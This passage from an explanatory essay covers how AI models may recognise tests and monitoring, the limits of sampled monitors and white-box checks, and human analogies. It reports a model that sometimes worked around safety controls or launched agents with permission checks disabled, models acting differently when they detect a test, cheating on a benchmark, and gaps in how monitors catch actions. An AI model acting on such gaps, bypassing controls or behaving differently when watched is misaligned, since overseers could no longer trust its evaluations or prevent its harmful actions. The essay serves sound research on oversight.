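Agents are harder to test with recorded tasks because they act on their surroundings. The recording contains only what the old model got back from files, websites and colleagues. If the new model does something else, testers have to make up the responses from that point on. Old conversations also don't include uses that nobody has thought of yet, so these tests predict how an agent will handle next month's routine work better than how it will handle its first week in a new kind of job.

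### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a model in use removes the need to simulate real conditions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI system reviews another's actions and written reasoning to stop harmful actions in time.

Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had a monitor check about 10% of the model's actions while its staff used early versions for programming. The monitor very rarely found security problems, such as changes the model had pushed to an internal system without an explicit request, and the model did not try to hide these problems. On most of the measures it studied, Anthropic also found no significant difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in early use. This is good evidence that recognising tests had not made the model behave very differently in everyday work.

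A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing something the model does only once. The action would have to happen 22 times for the sample to have a 90% chance of including at least one instance, and the monitor must also recognise it as a problem.

Later monitoring gave a rate for some problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks turned off in order to finish users' tasks. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored inside the company. At ten million responses a day, a rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly 1,000 incidents daily.

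Unless a monitor blocks a harmful action first, it can only report the harm afterwards. That may be acceptable for a bad line of code, which someone can replace, but not for a cyberattack on a hospital. A model may also recognise that it is being monitored, as it can recognise a test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

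### Checking whether the model believed the test

With white-box access, researchers can instead measure whether the model took each test for real use. They can then set aside the tests it recognised and judge it by the others, or suppress the recognition and run the tests again. This could recover useful evidence from otherwise worthless tests.

Discarding the tests a model recognises may leave few to use. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in all 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, so none of those would remain. It did so in over 80 of the 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, which would leave fewer than 20. Even 20 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. The remaining tests may also be unrepresentative. High-stakes scenarios tend to look suspicious, so discarding the suspicious ones could remove most of the situations that matter.

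Measurements of whether a model recognises a test can also be wrong. Natural language autoencoders sometimes produce false claims, and there is no independent record of whether the model believed it was being tested. A control such as Anthropic's random features helps, but suppressing a direction still leaves the model in an artificial situation, now with altered activations.

The most informative approach is to combine these methods and compare their results. If a model behaves the same in realistic tests and in monitored use, and suppressing its recognition of tests does not change its behaviour, then recognition is probably not distorting the results much. Consistent results would still provide little evidence about situations that none of the methods covered.

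### People who know that someone is watching

People also behave differently when someone is watching. Drivers slow down near speed cameras, and a restaurant kitchen may be cleaner on the day of an announced inspection. Institutions respond with unannounced inspections, complaints procedures and inspectors posing as customers. The researchers who sent invented résumés hid the experiment for the same reason, and the replies were useful because employers thought the applicants were real.

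People can still judge one another despite this, because most of what anyone knows about a colleague comes from ordinary days, over months or years. Colleagues, customers and friends see different sides of a person, and few people could keep up an act in front of all of them. Human conduct is also fairly stable, so people usually behave only somewhat differently when watched. A learner may check the mirrors more often during a driving test, but someone who can drive safely for an examiner rarely loses that ability afterwards.

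A new model has no such history, and nobody knows whether its behaviour changes only gradually. In peralice's experiment, one line about a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths. A model can also keep up a pretence without tiring, and because every copy has the same weights, a difference between behaviour in tests and in use could appear in all of them at once.

But researchers can run a model on the same task with and without a sign that it is a test, as many times as they like, which a driving examiner can't do with a learner. The reliability of the comparison depends on how closely the version without the sign resembles real use.
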